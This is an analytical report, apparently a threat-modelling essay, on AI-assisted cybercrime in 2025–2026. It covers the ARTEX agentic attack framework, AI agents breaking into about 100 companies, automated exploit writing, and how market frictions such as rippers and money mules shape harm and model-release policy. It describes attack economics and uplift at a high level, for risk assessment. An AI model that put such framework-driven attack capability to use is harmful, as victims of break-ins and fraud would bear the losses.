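Anthropic describes people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, including one who sold it as a service. That seller no longer needed a programmer, but added another product to the market. AI can therefore remove one transaction and create others, and the new customers may find it even harder to judge what they are buying.

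### ARTEX, a framework that anyone could download

The extortionist in 2025 had to devise a way of working with a general coding tool. By autumn 2026, attackers could download agentic attack frameworks that organised much of the work for them. The most widespread was ARTEX, which its developer had published for penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). On 8 October the developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub, after security companies had linked it to intrusions by government-aligned groups.

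ARTEX kept spreading after its removal. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports research by the security company Intezer, which counted the control panels, or consoles, that ARTEX users had left visible on the internet. Between 1 June and 24 November, 8,427 consoles appeared, 7,596 of them for the first time after the removal.

An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original was removed, and users had made more than 6,900 copies of it by 24 November. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

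ARTEX was already spreading quickly before 8 October, so we can't conclude that the removal caused the increase. The count implies that 831 consoles appeared before that date, and most of them must have appeared in September and early October, because fewer than 10 a week were appearing in August. News of the removal may have brought ARTEX more attention, but we can't tell how fast it would have spread without it.

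The number of consoles is also a poor estimate of the number of attackers. The Hacker News warns that many belong to researchers and professional testers, and that a console counts twice if it moves to another internet address. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, while 1,458 lasted at least 30. The count also misses attackers who hid their consoles. If one in ten of the roughly 4,200 consoles online in the last week belonged to an attacker, there would be about 420 such consoles, and each could search for victims day and night.

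ARTEX was free, so nobody had to pay a stranger and hope for delivery. Its ripper tax was therefore zero. Anyone using a modified copy still had to trust whoever modified it, because it could contain hidden code, as phishing kits sometimes do.

Running such an operation can also be cheap. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks, starting on 25 September. They succeeded at about 100 companies, including the equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The AI models cost about $5,000 to run, or roughly $50 per successful break-in.

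A single ransom of $60,000, close to the 2025 median that Chainalysis reported, would cover that bill 12 times over. The attacker could collect nothing from the other 99 companies and still profit, before counting his time and other expenses. Difficulty in collecting money therefore discourages attacks less when each attempt is this cheap. All 100 companies have to deal with a break-in, whether or not they pay.

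### The rise since September

Government agencies began to report more AI-driven attacks in November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this rise since September. The NCSC linked attackers' lower costs largely to freely available frameworks, which attackers combined with cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers.

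The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the frameworks' tools gave them no new capability, yet it credited the frameworks with an "uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if uplift means more successful attacks rather than new techniques, since an attacker who can try a known technique on more targets will break into more of them. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

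The NCSC's earlier annual report makes the timing less clear. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, reported that officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. Both can be true if attackers were mostly using older flaws, or if reports of attacks took several weeks to reach the agency.

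Google's findings complicate this explanation. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the company counted 22 attacks in August 2026 that used previously unknown flaws, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Google also found that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. Its figures cover the use of flaws with or without AI, so they don't show how much of the increase came from AI.

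In November Google described an operation that could, without human involvement, turn a newly released security patch into an attack on systems that had not installed it. This was more automated than the 2025 extortion case, where an operator still directed the campaign. The operation's server also held tools for removing other attackers' backdoors, a small example of the competition for hacked machines that Hughes and colleagues expected automation to intensify.

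Google warned of a flood of AI-generated exploits that people falsely claimed were effective. These exploits make it harder for criminals to find a working one on the underground market, which gives them another reason to have a model write and test one privately.

The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company TrendAI into three operations against Japanese organisations, in which the role of AI varied widely. In one operation, 44 AI agents divided the work and tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. In another, a person led the attack and used AI for planning and writing tools. An experienced operator ran the third and seems to have used AI only to develop software.

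TrendAI said that AI had "increased the attackers' workforce" without changing the kind of weakness they looked for. This is close to Coase's idea of moving work inside a firm, except that the new workers are software. The operator of the human-led operation needed fewer human helpers but had a new cost in AI computing power. The operation also aimed to get large amounts of that power cheaply by breaking into other organisations' systems.

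The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and a broader warning on 5 December. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI used "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order. The FBI announced no arrests and didn't identify the people responsible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA separately said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that involved automated AI tools.

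### Counting published incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the broadest public list of reported attacks in which the use of AI is stated or credibly suspected. It had 289 entries by 17 November 2026: five from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. The monthly rate in 2026 was about two and a half times the rate in 2025.

The role of AI in the listed attacks also grew. None of the 2024 entries described AI carrying out attack work itself, but 13 of 80 did in 2025 and 79 of 177 did in 2026. Across all 289 cases, however, AI only assisted a person in 197 and ran the attack on its own in 25.

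The list's maintainers rate the use of AI as confirmed in 146 cases, strongly supported in 110 and suspected in 33. Only 57 of the 289 cases had coverage from two or more independent publishers, so most entries depend on a single organisation's account.

These entries are not a representative sample of attacks. An incident gets onto the list only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was used and publishes a report. AI companies now look for misuse more actively, and journalists are more interested in it than they were in 2023. The frameworks also leave obvious traces, according to Google and the NCSC, so investigators may detect them more often than they detect careful human intruders. An attacker who used AI only to write a convincing email may leave no sign of it.

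The list also can't show how many attacks would have happened without AI. If there were 100 attacks last year, all by hand, and this year there are 60 by hand and 80 with AI, the AI count has risen by 80 but the total by only 40, because some attackers have switched to AI. The harm could have grown by more or less than 40%, since one attack may cost a victim far more than another.

### Criminals and state groups

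*AI Hacking Incidents* covers both criminals and groups that work for governments. All five of its entries for February 2024 concern state-affiliated groups that had used ChatGPT. The FBI likewise says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, and Google found both financially motivated attackers and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with similar frameworks.

Most espionage groups don't need to sell what they steal. A government can pay its staff, train them and wait years for useful information, so rippers, mule shortages and low ransom payments hardly affect such a group. If AI doubles the number of networks the group can search, it benefits without having to find a buyer. A count dominated by state groups would therefore be weak evidence of whether market frictions still limit crime.

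North Korea is harder to classify, since its operatives often work for money. Anthropic describes North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences and then to do the work. They appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude. Such workers previously needed extensive training.

The North Korean case is one of the clearer examples of AI replacing skill, in contrast to the cases of beginners on the forums who failed. The North Koreans had help that a lone beginner lacks, including an organisation that could support many accounts. They could also collect money unusually easily, because the victim was an employer who paid them a salary.

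### What fraud victims reported

Loss figures come closer to measuring harm than incident counts, but the available ones mostly concern scams. PPC Land reports that the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that referred to AI in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. In total, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about online crime that year, with losses of $20.877 billion.

The complaints that mentioned AI were about 2% of the total and accounted for about 4% of the losses. Their average loss was roughly $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million lost in these complaints, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims of those scams often lose large amounts even without AI, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubled what a scammer could take.

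The true figure could be higher or lower than $893 million. The FBI said it may have undercounted, and victims often can't tell that AI wrote the messages. But some people may mention AI only because the scammer promised profits from an AI trading program, even if he used no AI. The $893 million also includes losses that would have occurred without AI, so it isn't an estimate of uplift.

Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the $893 million that victims linked to AI would have been lost without it, that amount would explain only about a fifth of the increase. It is therefore hard to attribute most of the growth to AI that victims recognised, but AI they didn't notice could have had a larger effect.

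### Why the forums look different

The forum studies found little sign that AI had transformed hacking. A few months later, however, agencies described a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks. The table compares the main evidence.

| Evidence | Period | People covered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts studied by Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to 10 July 2026 | People who post on open forums | What they say they do with AI |
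| *AI Hacking Incidents* | January 2023 to 17 November 2026 | Criminals and state groups | Published reports of attacks |
| ARTEX consoles | June to 24 November 2026 | Attackers, researchers and testers | Visible copies of one framework |
| NCSC observations | Since September 2026 | Organisations known to the agency | AI-assisted attacks |
| FBI complaints | 2025 | Victims who reported online crime | Losses in cases that mention AI |

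Timing explains part of the difference. The forum data end on 10 July, before ARTEX became common and before the rise the NCSC described. Hughes and colleagues suggested that criminals might not be using agents for full automation because most legitimate companies had not yet managed it either, and they expected new criminal markets if that changed. Their conclusion that hacking had seen no major disruption by mid-2026 is compatible with a sharp change in the autumn.

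But timing can't explain everything, because the extortion campaign against 17 organisations took place in 2025. Someone who can run such a campaign has little reason to ask for help on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues suggest the real innovation may be happening in quite different communities, such as those devoted to experimenting with AI.

ARTEX fits that suggestion. Its developer published it openly as a security tool, so people could copy it without visiting a criminal forum. Sellers also have less to offer when a program is free and a model can help install it. The absence of a market in guides and add-on services was reasonable evidence against widespread AI hacking up to July, but it is weaker evidence about frameworks like ARTEX.

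Open models may also have improved. Forum users in the earlier data complained that the models they could run themselves were slow and much less useful than commercial ones. By November, the NCSC was describing the open models that attackers used as cheap and capable. If both descriptions were accurate, results from 2025 would understate what a lone attacker could do a year later.

The sources also measure different outcomes. Forum members often judged AI by whether it made them money, while agencies counted attacks. If attacks rise by 50% and the share of victims who pay falls by a third, attackers as a group earn the same as before. The ransomware figures from 2025 and 2026 show a similar pattern, with record numbers of named victims and low payment rates. Agencies can therefore see far more attacks even when forum members say AI hasn't raised their income.

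These explanations reconcile the two bodies of evidence, but they don't establish that Coase's argument explains the rise. His argument predicts that attackers with AI will buy less from strangers, but nobody has yet compared what the same group of criminals bought before and after adopting an agentic framework.

### What remains unexplained

It is unclear why the increase began in September. The availability of agentic frameworks alone can't explain the timing, because two of ARTEX's competitors, PentAGI and Cairn, were online before June, and attackers had used CyberStrikeAI in an earlier campaign. Better or cheaper models might explain it, as might the publicity around ARTEX. Researchers could separate some of these effects by running the same framework in a controlled test with models from early and late 2026.

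We also don't know how many of the attackers had broken into companies before, so we can't tell whether AI is mainly making experienced criminals faster or has removed a barrier that kept many people out. The TrendAI cases include at least one experienced operator, but three cases are too few to generalize to the thousands of people who installed ARTEX. We could eventually find out from police files.

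The largest gap concerns what happens after a break-in. An attacker with access to 100 companies could extort them, sell the access, or be unable to use most of it. If many attackers are selling, more stolen access should appear on underground markets and its price should fall. If they are extorting victims themselves, more small groups should appear on leak sites. Check Point's count of 117 ransomware groups in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with this, but most of that quarter came before the rise, and the count doesn't show which groups used AI.

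## Putting market frictions into a misuse threat model

Attackers who can't make use of most of their break-ins earn little from them, but the victims still suffer losses. A threat model therefore needs separate estimates of what criminals earn and what victims lose.

### From a test result to victims

An analyst has to begin with a particular actor, since an AI model that greatly improves a novice's chances may do nothing for an expert. The analyst then lists the steps this actor must complete, finds the one that limits output, and asks how much the AI model helps with that step compared with whatever the actor would have used instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that this exercise is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks.

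Suppose a group of extortionists makes 1,000 attempts a month. It gains access to 5% of its targets, and 20% of those victims pay, so it breaches 50 victims and collects 10 payouts. An AI model then triples the access rate to 15%, so the group breaches 150 victims and could collect 30 payouts. If its launderer can handle only 15 payments a month, the group collects only 15 payouts but still breaches 150 victims.

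With N attempts, an access rate a, a share p of victims who pay, and a cash-out capacity K,

breached victims = N × a

payouts = N × a × p or K, whichever is smaller.

| Change | Breached victims | Payouts without a capacity limit | Payouts with a limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Access rate triples | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| Share who pay doubles | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Attempts and access rate both triple | 450 | 90 | 15 |

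In the last row, the extortionists earn only 50% more than at the start, although they have breached nine times as many victims.

A laboratory result rarely means that the real access rate will triple. If only 40% of attempts use the AI model, the overall access rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%, which gives 90 breached victims and 18 possible payouts. Real networks may be better defended than those in the test, and safeguards may stop some users. But easier extortion may draw people from other crimes, which would raise N.

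### Proportional losses and fixed capacity

Some frictions reduce criminals' income by a fixed percentage. If 80% of victims refuse to pay, ten times as many breaches still produce ten times as many payouts. The ripper tax and a bank that stops 90% of fraudulent transfers work the same way. Criminals can make up for these losses by making more attempts, if attempts are cheap enough.

A criminal group's capacity can be limited by how many mule accounts or ransom negotiators it has. Once it has used them all, extra attempts bring in nothing until it finds more.

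Few capacities stay fixed for long. If a launderer can't take more work, higher commissions may attract others, and K may rise from 15 this month to 30 by next year. K also depends on whose capacity the analyst is measuring. One gang may have run out of mule accounts while the wider market has plenty, so a new gang with better contacts can still grow. It is reasonable to treat K as fixed when estimating harm over the next few weeks, but a two-year estimate should include some growth.

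A capacity limit could also reduce the number of victims if attackers responded to it. At a 20% payment rate, a group that can process only 15 payouts needs 75 breached victims, which would take 500 attempts at the higher access rate. The group could save effort by stopping there instead of breaching the other 75.

But stopping saves little when break-ins are cheap. They cost roughly $50 each in the autumn 2026 campaign against more than 1,200 websites. At that price, the 75 surplus break-ins would cost about $3,750, which a group might pay to choose the 15 richest victims from a larger pool. The group also doesn't know in advance which victims will pay. And several small groups that share a launderer don't coordinate, so each may keep attacking after their combined output has passed the launderer's limit.

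### What victims lose when criminals earn little

Suppose each breach in the example costs the victim $100,000 in recovery work, and each payout is $50,000. Before AI, victims lose $5.5 million a month. After AI triples the access rate, they lose $16.5 million a month without a capacity limit and $15.75 million with a limit of 15. The limit halves the extortionists' income but reduces victims' losses by less than 5%.

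Published figures show a similar imbalance. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for the research organisation SaferAI. One covers ransomware attacks on firms with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They estimate that recovering from a successful attack made without AI costs such a firm $650,000. They put the average ransom at $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. If every victim refused to pay, the cost per attack would fall by only about a fifth, or less if refusing made recovery more expensive.

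Even the recovery bill may omit some of a firm's losses. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists disruption, legal fees and reputational damage among the costs that firms face whether or not they pay a ransom.

In bank fraud, the thief's income and the victim's losses are more closely linked than in ransomware. If a bank reverses a transfer before the mule forwards the money, the thief gets nothing and the account holder gets the money back. Cash-out frictions therefore protect victims of bank fraud much better than victims of ransomware. A threat model that applied the same discount for frictions to all cybercrime would be wrong about at least one of these crimes.

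*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) for the research organisation GovAI, provides a baseline for total harm, estimating that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides this into $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in businesses' losses and response costs, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. Criminals receive none of the defence spending and only part of what businesses lose or spend.

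On that baseline, a 0.2% increase from AI would add $1 billion in damage, and a 2% increase would add $10 billion. But the estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so nobody could detect either increase by watching the total. Analysts instead have to build up an estimate of AI's contribution from particular actors and steps.

### Which actors need the market

The table sorts actors by how much they depend on other criminals.

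| Actor | What the actor usually needs from other criminals | What mainly limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forum novices | Tools, advice, stolen data and cash-out | Skill, rippers and cash-out |
| Organised fraud groups | Accounts and laundering, often from known partners | Victims' caution and banks' checks |
| Ransomware groups | Laundering, and sometimes access to networks | Staff time and network defences |
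| States | Very little | Network defences and the state's own priorities |
| People seeking destruction | Nothing, or materials that are hard to obtain | Technical difficulty and how few people want to do it |
| Harassers | Nothing, or a cheap tool | Safeguards and moderation by online platforms |

Forum novices face the most frictions, so in principle they gain most if an AI model lets them supply themselves. But poor earnings don't necessarily drive them away. Herley and Florêncio compare them to the more than 100,000 prospectors who set out for the Klondike during the gold rush. The prospectors spent an average of $1,000 each, or about $100 million in total, to reach gold worth about $50 million, and a few hundred at most got rich. If novices behave like prospectors, a threat model shouldn't assume that they will stop once the average attempt loses money.

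Organised fraud groups already have ways to receive and move money, so a proportional model fits them better than it fits a novice. They also steal on a very large scale. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) reports that victims reported a record $15.9 billion in scam losses, and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. A modest improvement in these groups' ability to persuade victims could therefore cause more harm than a large improvement in novices' ability. We can learn little about these groups from research on forums, because Hughes and colleagues deliberately left organised crime groups and states out of their study.

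Ransomware groups depend on victims agreeing to pay, but a group with enough staff could respond to refusals by attacking more organisations. Murray and colleagues consider a ten-person group that wants one ransom a month. If about 10% of its attacks succeed technically and 30% of those victims pay, it needs 400 attempts a year. By the same reasoning, it would need 800 if only 15% paid.

Staff time is the main limit on the number of attempts in that example. Murray and colleagues estimate that an average attempt takes one person four or five days, and that the group could manage about 150 attempts a year. They settle on 200 a year after also considering past attack rates. An AI model that took over half of the manual work might double the number of attempts, even if it were no better at breaking in than the people it replaced.

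States don't have to sell the secrets they steal, so market frictions offer almost no protection against espionage. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that hostile states are behind most of the nationally significant attacks on Britain. North Korea is an exception when it steals cryptocurrency, because it still has to launder the money.

States may get less uplift than novices, since many already employ skilled people. But a skilled team can use a strong model better than a beginner can. The same report warns that AI is making it easier for people with enough skill and knowledge to find and exploit flaws at scale.

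People who want to destroy something achieve their aim once the damage is done. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines programs that spread from machine to machine and damage data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The main bottleneck is writing an "elite exploit", which works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write one, the extra damage would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

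The estimate draws on past cases and a small survey of security experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed this capability was widely available. GovAI describes the uncertainty as high.

An attack that needs no market can still be very difficult. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarises a study of the US power grid, which concluded that a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid. A threat model for this attack should leave out rippers and money mules, but it still has to explain how the attacker could cause that much more disruption.

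Harassers don't need to cash out because their goal is to distress the victim. They also need only a photograph, a tool that alters it, and somewhere to post the result. In early 2026, people used the image generator of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with misuse that requires skilled people to adapt a model. When anyone who opens the app can make such images, the uplift to an ordinary harasser can be large, and the model's refusals may be the only obstacle to making them.

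### Hoaxes and stings in nuclear smuggling

People who want a weapon may still have to buy materials, and some sellers have cheated them. In the 1990s, a Sudanese officer offered al-Qaeda a cylinder of what he said was weapons-grade uranium for $1.5 million. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), al-Qaeda apparently bought it and then discovered it was fake. Swindlers have also spent decades selling "red mercury", a nonexistent substance supposedly used in nuclear weapons. In *The Doomsday Scam*, Chivers (2015) describes how a contact in Islamic State asked an arms smuggler to find some.

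These buyers, like people buying stolen passwords, couldn't easily test the goods. Sellers of something this rare also have few repeat customers, so they gain little from a good reputation.

Some sellers had real nuclear material, but the buyers were police. In 2010 officers in Georgia arrested two men who had brought 18 grams of highly enriched uranium to a meeting with an undercover agent. In 1994 German police seized more than 300 grams of plutonium at Munich airport after undercover agents had posed as buyers. Critics argued that the agents had created the demand, so the number of seizures may be a poor measure of how many genuine buyers exist.

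Hoaxes and stings should make both sides wary, a friction much like the ripper tax. But the record can't show how often real sellers meet real buyers. Police know about the deals they set up, and some failed deals come out in court or in the press, but a successful sale might stay secret for years. The known cases are therefore good evidence that buying nuclear material is risky and that fakes are common, but weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

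This evidence applies only partly to chemical and biological weapons. A small group can't make its own weapons-grade uranium, so it has to steal some or find a supplier. Other weapons may not require a criminal supplier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, made the sarin itself. Its attempts to use anthrax failed for technical reasons rather than because a seller cheated it.

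AI also affects some of these frictions more than others. A model cannot supply uranium, but it could supply advice. Previously, a plotter who needed advice had to approach an expert, who might refuse, lie or call the police. A model could remove that risk, although the company running it might notice the requests. Hoaxes and stings therefore offer the most protection when a plotter has to buy something scarce or recruit somebody, and the least when the plotter lacks knowledge.

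Nobody has reliably quantified how market frictions affect the harm from AI misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to use the same risk model for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support a quantitative threshold.

### How published models estimate uplift

The published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks describe break-ins in much more detail than what happens to the proceeds.

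*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measures uplift as a reduction in the resources an attacker needs, such as time, effort and expertise. The researchers compare the method to measuring inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack, and looked for the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise. They then tested whether a model could do the work at those stages.

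Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It passed 40% of the tests of avoiding detection but only about 6% of those that required exploiting a flaw. Current models are far more capable, so the method is now more useful than these scores.

The attack chain in this framework has seven stages, and the tests for the last stage cover getting data out of the victim's network. The chain has no stage for selling the data or collecting a ransom. That is reasonable for espionage, where the data is often what the attacker wanted, but it can mislead for theft. Suppose a fraud costs $1,000 to carry out, with $600 going to technical work and $400 to cash-out. If AI cuts the technical cost by 90%, the total falls to $460. But a gang with enough mule accounts for only three thefts a month still commits three. Its profit rises by $540 per theft, and the number of victims stays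 the same.

Some companies' definitions of dangerous capability have the same weakness. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites the AI company Magic, which set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks.

Murray and colleagues estimate harm more directly, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Their most likely values for the ransomware example without AI are ten groups, 200 attempts per group, and a 6.4% success rate, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. At $815,000 each, including the average ransom, the damage comes to about $104 million.

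The 6.4% success rate comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at nine steps. For instance, Murray and colleagues give attackers a 60% chance of getting into the network and a 50% chance of running their programs once inside. If AI raised that 50% to 75%, the overall success rate would rise by half, to 9.6%. AI could add little at a step that already succeeds 90% of the time, because that rate can rise only to 100%. The calculation shows where AI could raise the success rate most, but it still lets harm grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

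To estimate uplift in the ransomware example, nine human experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five imaginary experts. Its instructions, which appear in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), include a statement that it has been overconfident in the past.

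The results suggest that the best models of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. For ransomware, where both human experts and a language model gave estimates, the experts' estimates of total uplift could be more than ten times higher. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the model and that defenders don't adapt.

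Murray and colleagues model criminal trade only in part. In one scenario, a broker steals passwords through phishing and sells them. They model the phishing in detail but estimate only roughly what the buyers do, and they consider only buyers who use the passwords for ransomware. They suggest linking this model to the ransomware model, and that link would be the natural place to include rippers. If a broker offers 1,000 passwords and 40% don't work or have already been sold to someone else, buyers can start at most 600 attacks with them.

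In the ransomware example, Murray and colleagues treat cash-out as a mixer fee of 1% to 3%, which they don't expect to limit the number of attacks. Leaving out any other cash-out friction probably matters little for ransomware, since most of the damage they count is recovery cost. It would matter more in their phishing scenario, where an amateur diverts a company's payment to a false account that the bank could freeze.

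Anterola and colleagues use a similar multiplication and add a factor for how widely a developer releases the model. They start from the GovAI baseline of $500 billion. Their evidence of capability comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. None of the earlier models in their comparison had completed it.

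Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases the number of attacks and, for some attackers, the chance of success, while the damage per success stays the same. Under their central assumptions, keeping the extra damage below $1 billion a year would require reducing attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion a year in damage. They stress that they chose many of the inputs themselves and that the results are illustrative.

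The $67 billion could be too high because the multiplication has no ceiling and leaves out competition among attackers for the same victims and any shortage of mules or launderers. Including those limits would lower the estimate, though by much less for ransomware than for bank fraud. The estimate could instead be too low if AI helps attackers reach larger organisations or find more valuable data, because the calculation holds the damage per success constant.

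GovAI's worm model accounts more explicitly than the others for how willing capable people are to attack. This factor would be a good place to include market frictions in models of profit-driven crime, since a skilled person who expects to lose most of the proceeds to rippers, mules and frozen accounts has less reason to start. The Klondike comparison suggests that these models should use the reward the person expects, which may be much higher than what people actually earn.

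### Can defences elsewhere do the job?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should stop most misuse downstream of the model. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email often can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the text may be identical. Email filters and web browsers can detect signs that the model has no access to, such as a suspicious sender or a fake website.

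The evidence on cash-out supports defences at that stage against bank fraud. A bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer protects the customer whether the thief wrote the scam email by hand, bought it, or generated it with a chatbot or an open-weight model.

But many downstream defences stop only a percentage of attacks, so they don't keep harm constant when attempts become cheaper and attackers make more of them. A filter that blocks 99% of phishing emails lets through 10,000 out of a million. If AI increases the number of emails to ten million, the filter has to block 99.9% to let through the same number.

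Defenders may also be slow. In the warning that The Record reported, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovers old flaws, and said that some old systems may be impossible to secure. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their estimates partly because they assumed attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws first.

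The attacks since September 2026 offer evidence for both sides. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, which suggests that downstream defences can work against AI-assisted attacks. But many organisations hadn't adopted those defences, and attackers got in. A threat model should use the defences victims actually have, which may be much weaker than the best available.

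The disagreement is sharpest over actors who don't need to cash out. Banks can't reverse a worm's damage, and taking down a fake nude image doesn't undo the distress of the person in it. Defences against these harms have to work before the damage occurs, so restrictions on the model may add more protection than they do against bank fraud. But respondents to GovAI's worm survey disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

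## What market frictions mean for releasing a model

A company with a finished model has to choose a release policy before experts agree on the risks. It can start from the marginal-risk test, which compares the harm people would do after the release with the harm they could do anyway with what is already available. Marginal risk is uplift added up over everyone who might misuse the model.

### Compared with what?

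*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early, six-step version of the test for open-weight models. The analyst names a threat and the people behind it, estimates how much of this harm already happens, and describes the defences that already limit it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete, though they add that this doesn't make the studies wrong.

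They also worked through two examples of their own. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open-weight model for it. They judged the marginal risk from fake nude images to be considerable. Someone could adapt an open-weight model to produce images of a particular person, and non-experts found the adapted model much easier to use than photo-editing software. Many of these models ran on a laptop or a phone, so it was too late to stop them spreading.

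The judgement about software flaws is now out of date, because by autumn 2026 attackers were combining open-weight models with agentic attack frameworks. Kapoor and colleagues had said that it depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. Marginal-risk estimates therefore need to be dated, and repeated as models and defences change.

The answer also depends on whether an analyst compares an open-weight model with a search engine or with a similar model on a company's servers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the company's model is safe, because people get around its safeguards too.

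Using the previous release as the baseline also creates a problem that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" scenario. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the harm that was possible before it, each increase looks small, but together they raise the possible harm by 63%. The remedy is to decide how much total risk is tolerable before assessing any single release.

### Frictions can raise marginal risk as well as lower it

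Market frictions affect the test in two places. Dishonest sellers reduce the harm in the baseline, because many would-be offenders never get a working tool. If a model can supply the tool, it adds more harm than it would in an honest market. Cash-out frictions then limit how many of the extra attempts end in theft.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each want the same program. Anyone who gets it commits one theft a month, and anyone who is cheated by a seller gives up. A new model would give 900 of the 1,000 a working version.

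| Buyers cheated in the existing market | Thefts before release | Thefts after release | Increase | Increase if mule accounts allow only 500 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 200 | 900 | 700 | 300 |

Rippers may therefore be a reason against wider release, even if a developer cites them as a reason for it. The more criminals cheat one another over something the model can supply, the more the release adds to what criminals can do. Only the frictions that the model leaves in place, such as a shortage of mule accounts, make the release safer.

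Earlier releases also raise the baseline. Once an open-weight release gives 850 of the fraudsters a working program, the next model can add only 50 thefts. Each later developer can then truthfully say that its release changes little.

### What a developer can still change afterwards

Estimates like these will often be wrong, so it matters whether the developer can correct a mistake. With a hosted model, people send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, and safeguards check the inputs and outputs. A developer can also host a model only for users it has vetted, usually with fewer refusals. With an open-weight release, users get a copy of the model itself.

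| After release, can the developer... | Hosted for everyone | Hosted for vetted users | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| see how people use it? | Yes | Yes, and it knows who they are | Only through hosting companies that agree to help |
| ban a user? | Yes, but the user may return under another name | Yes, and returning is harder | No |
| strengthen the safeguards? | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Only in a new version, which users can ignore |
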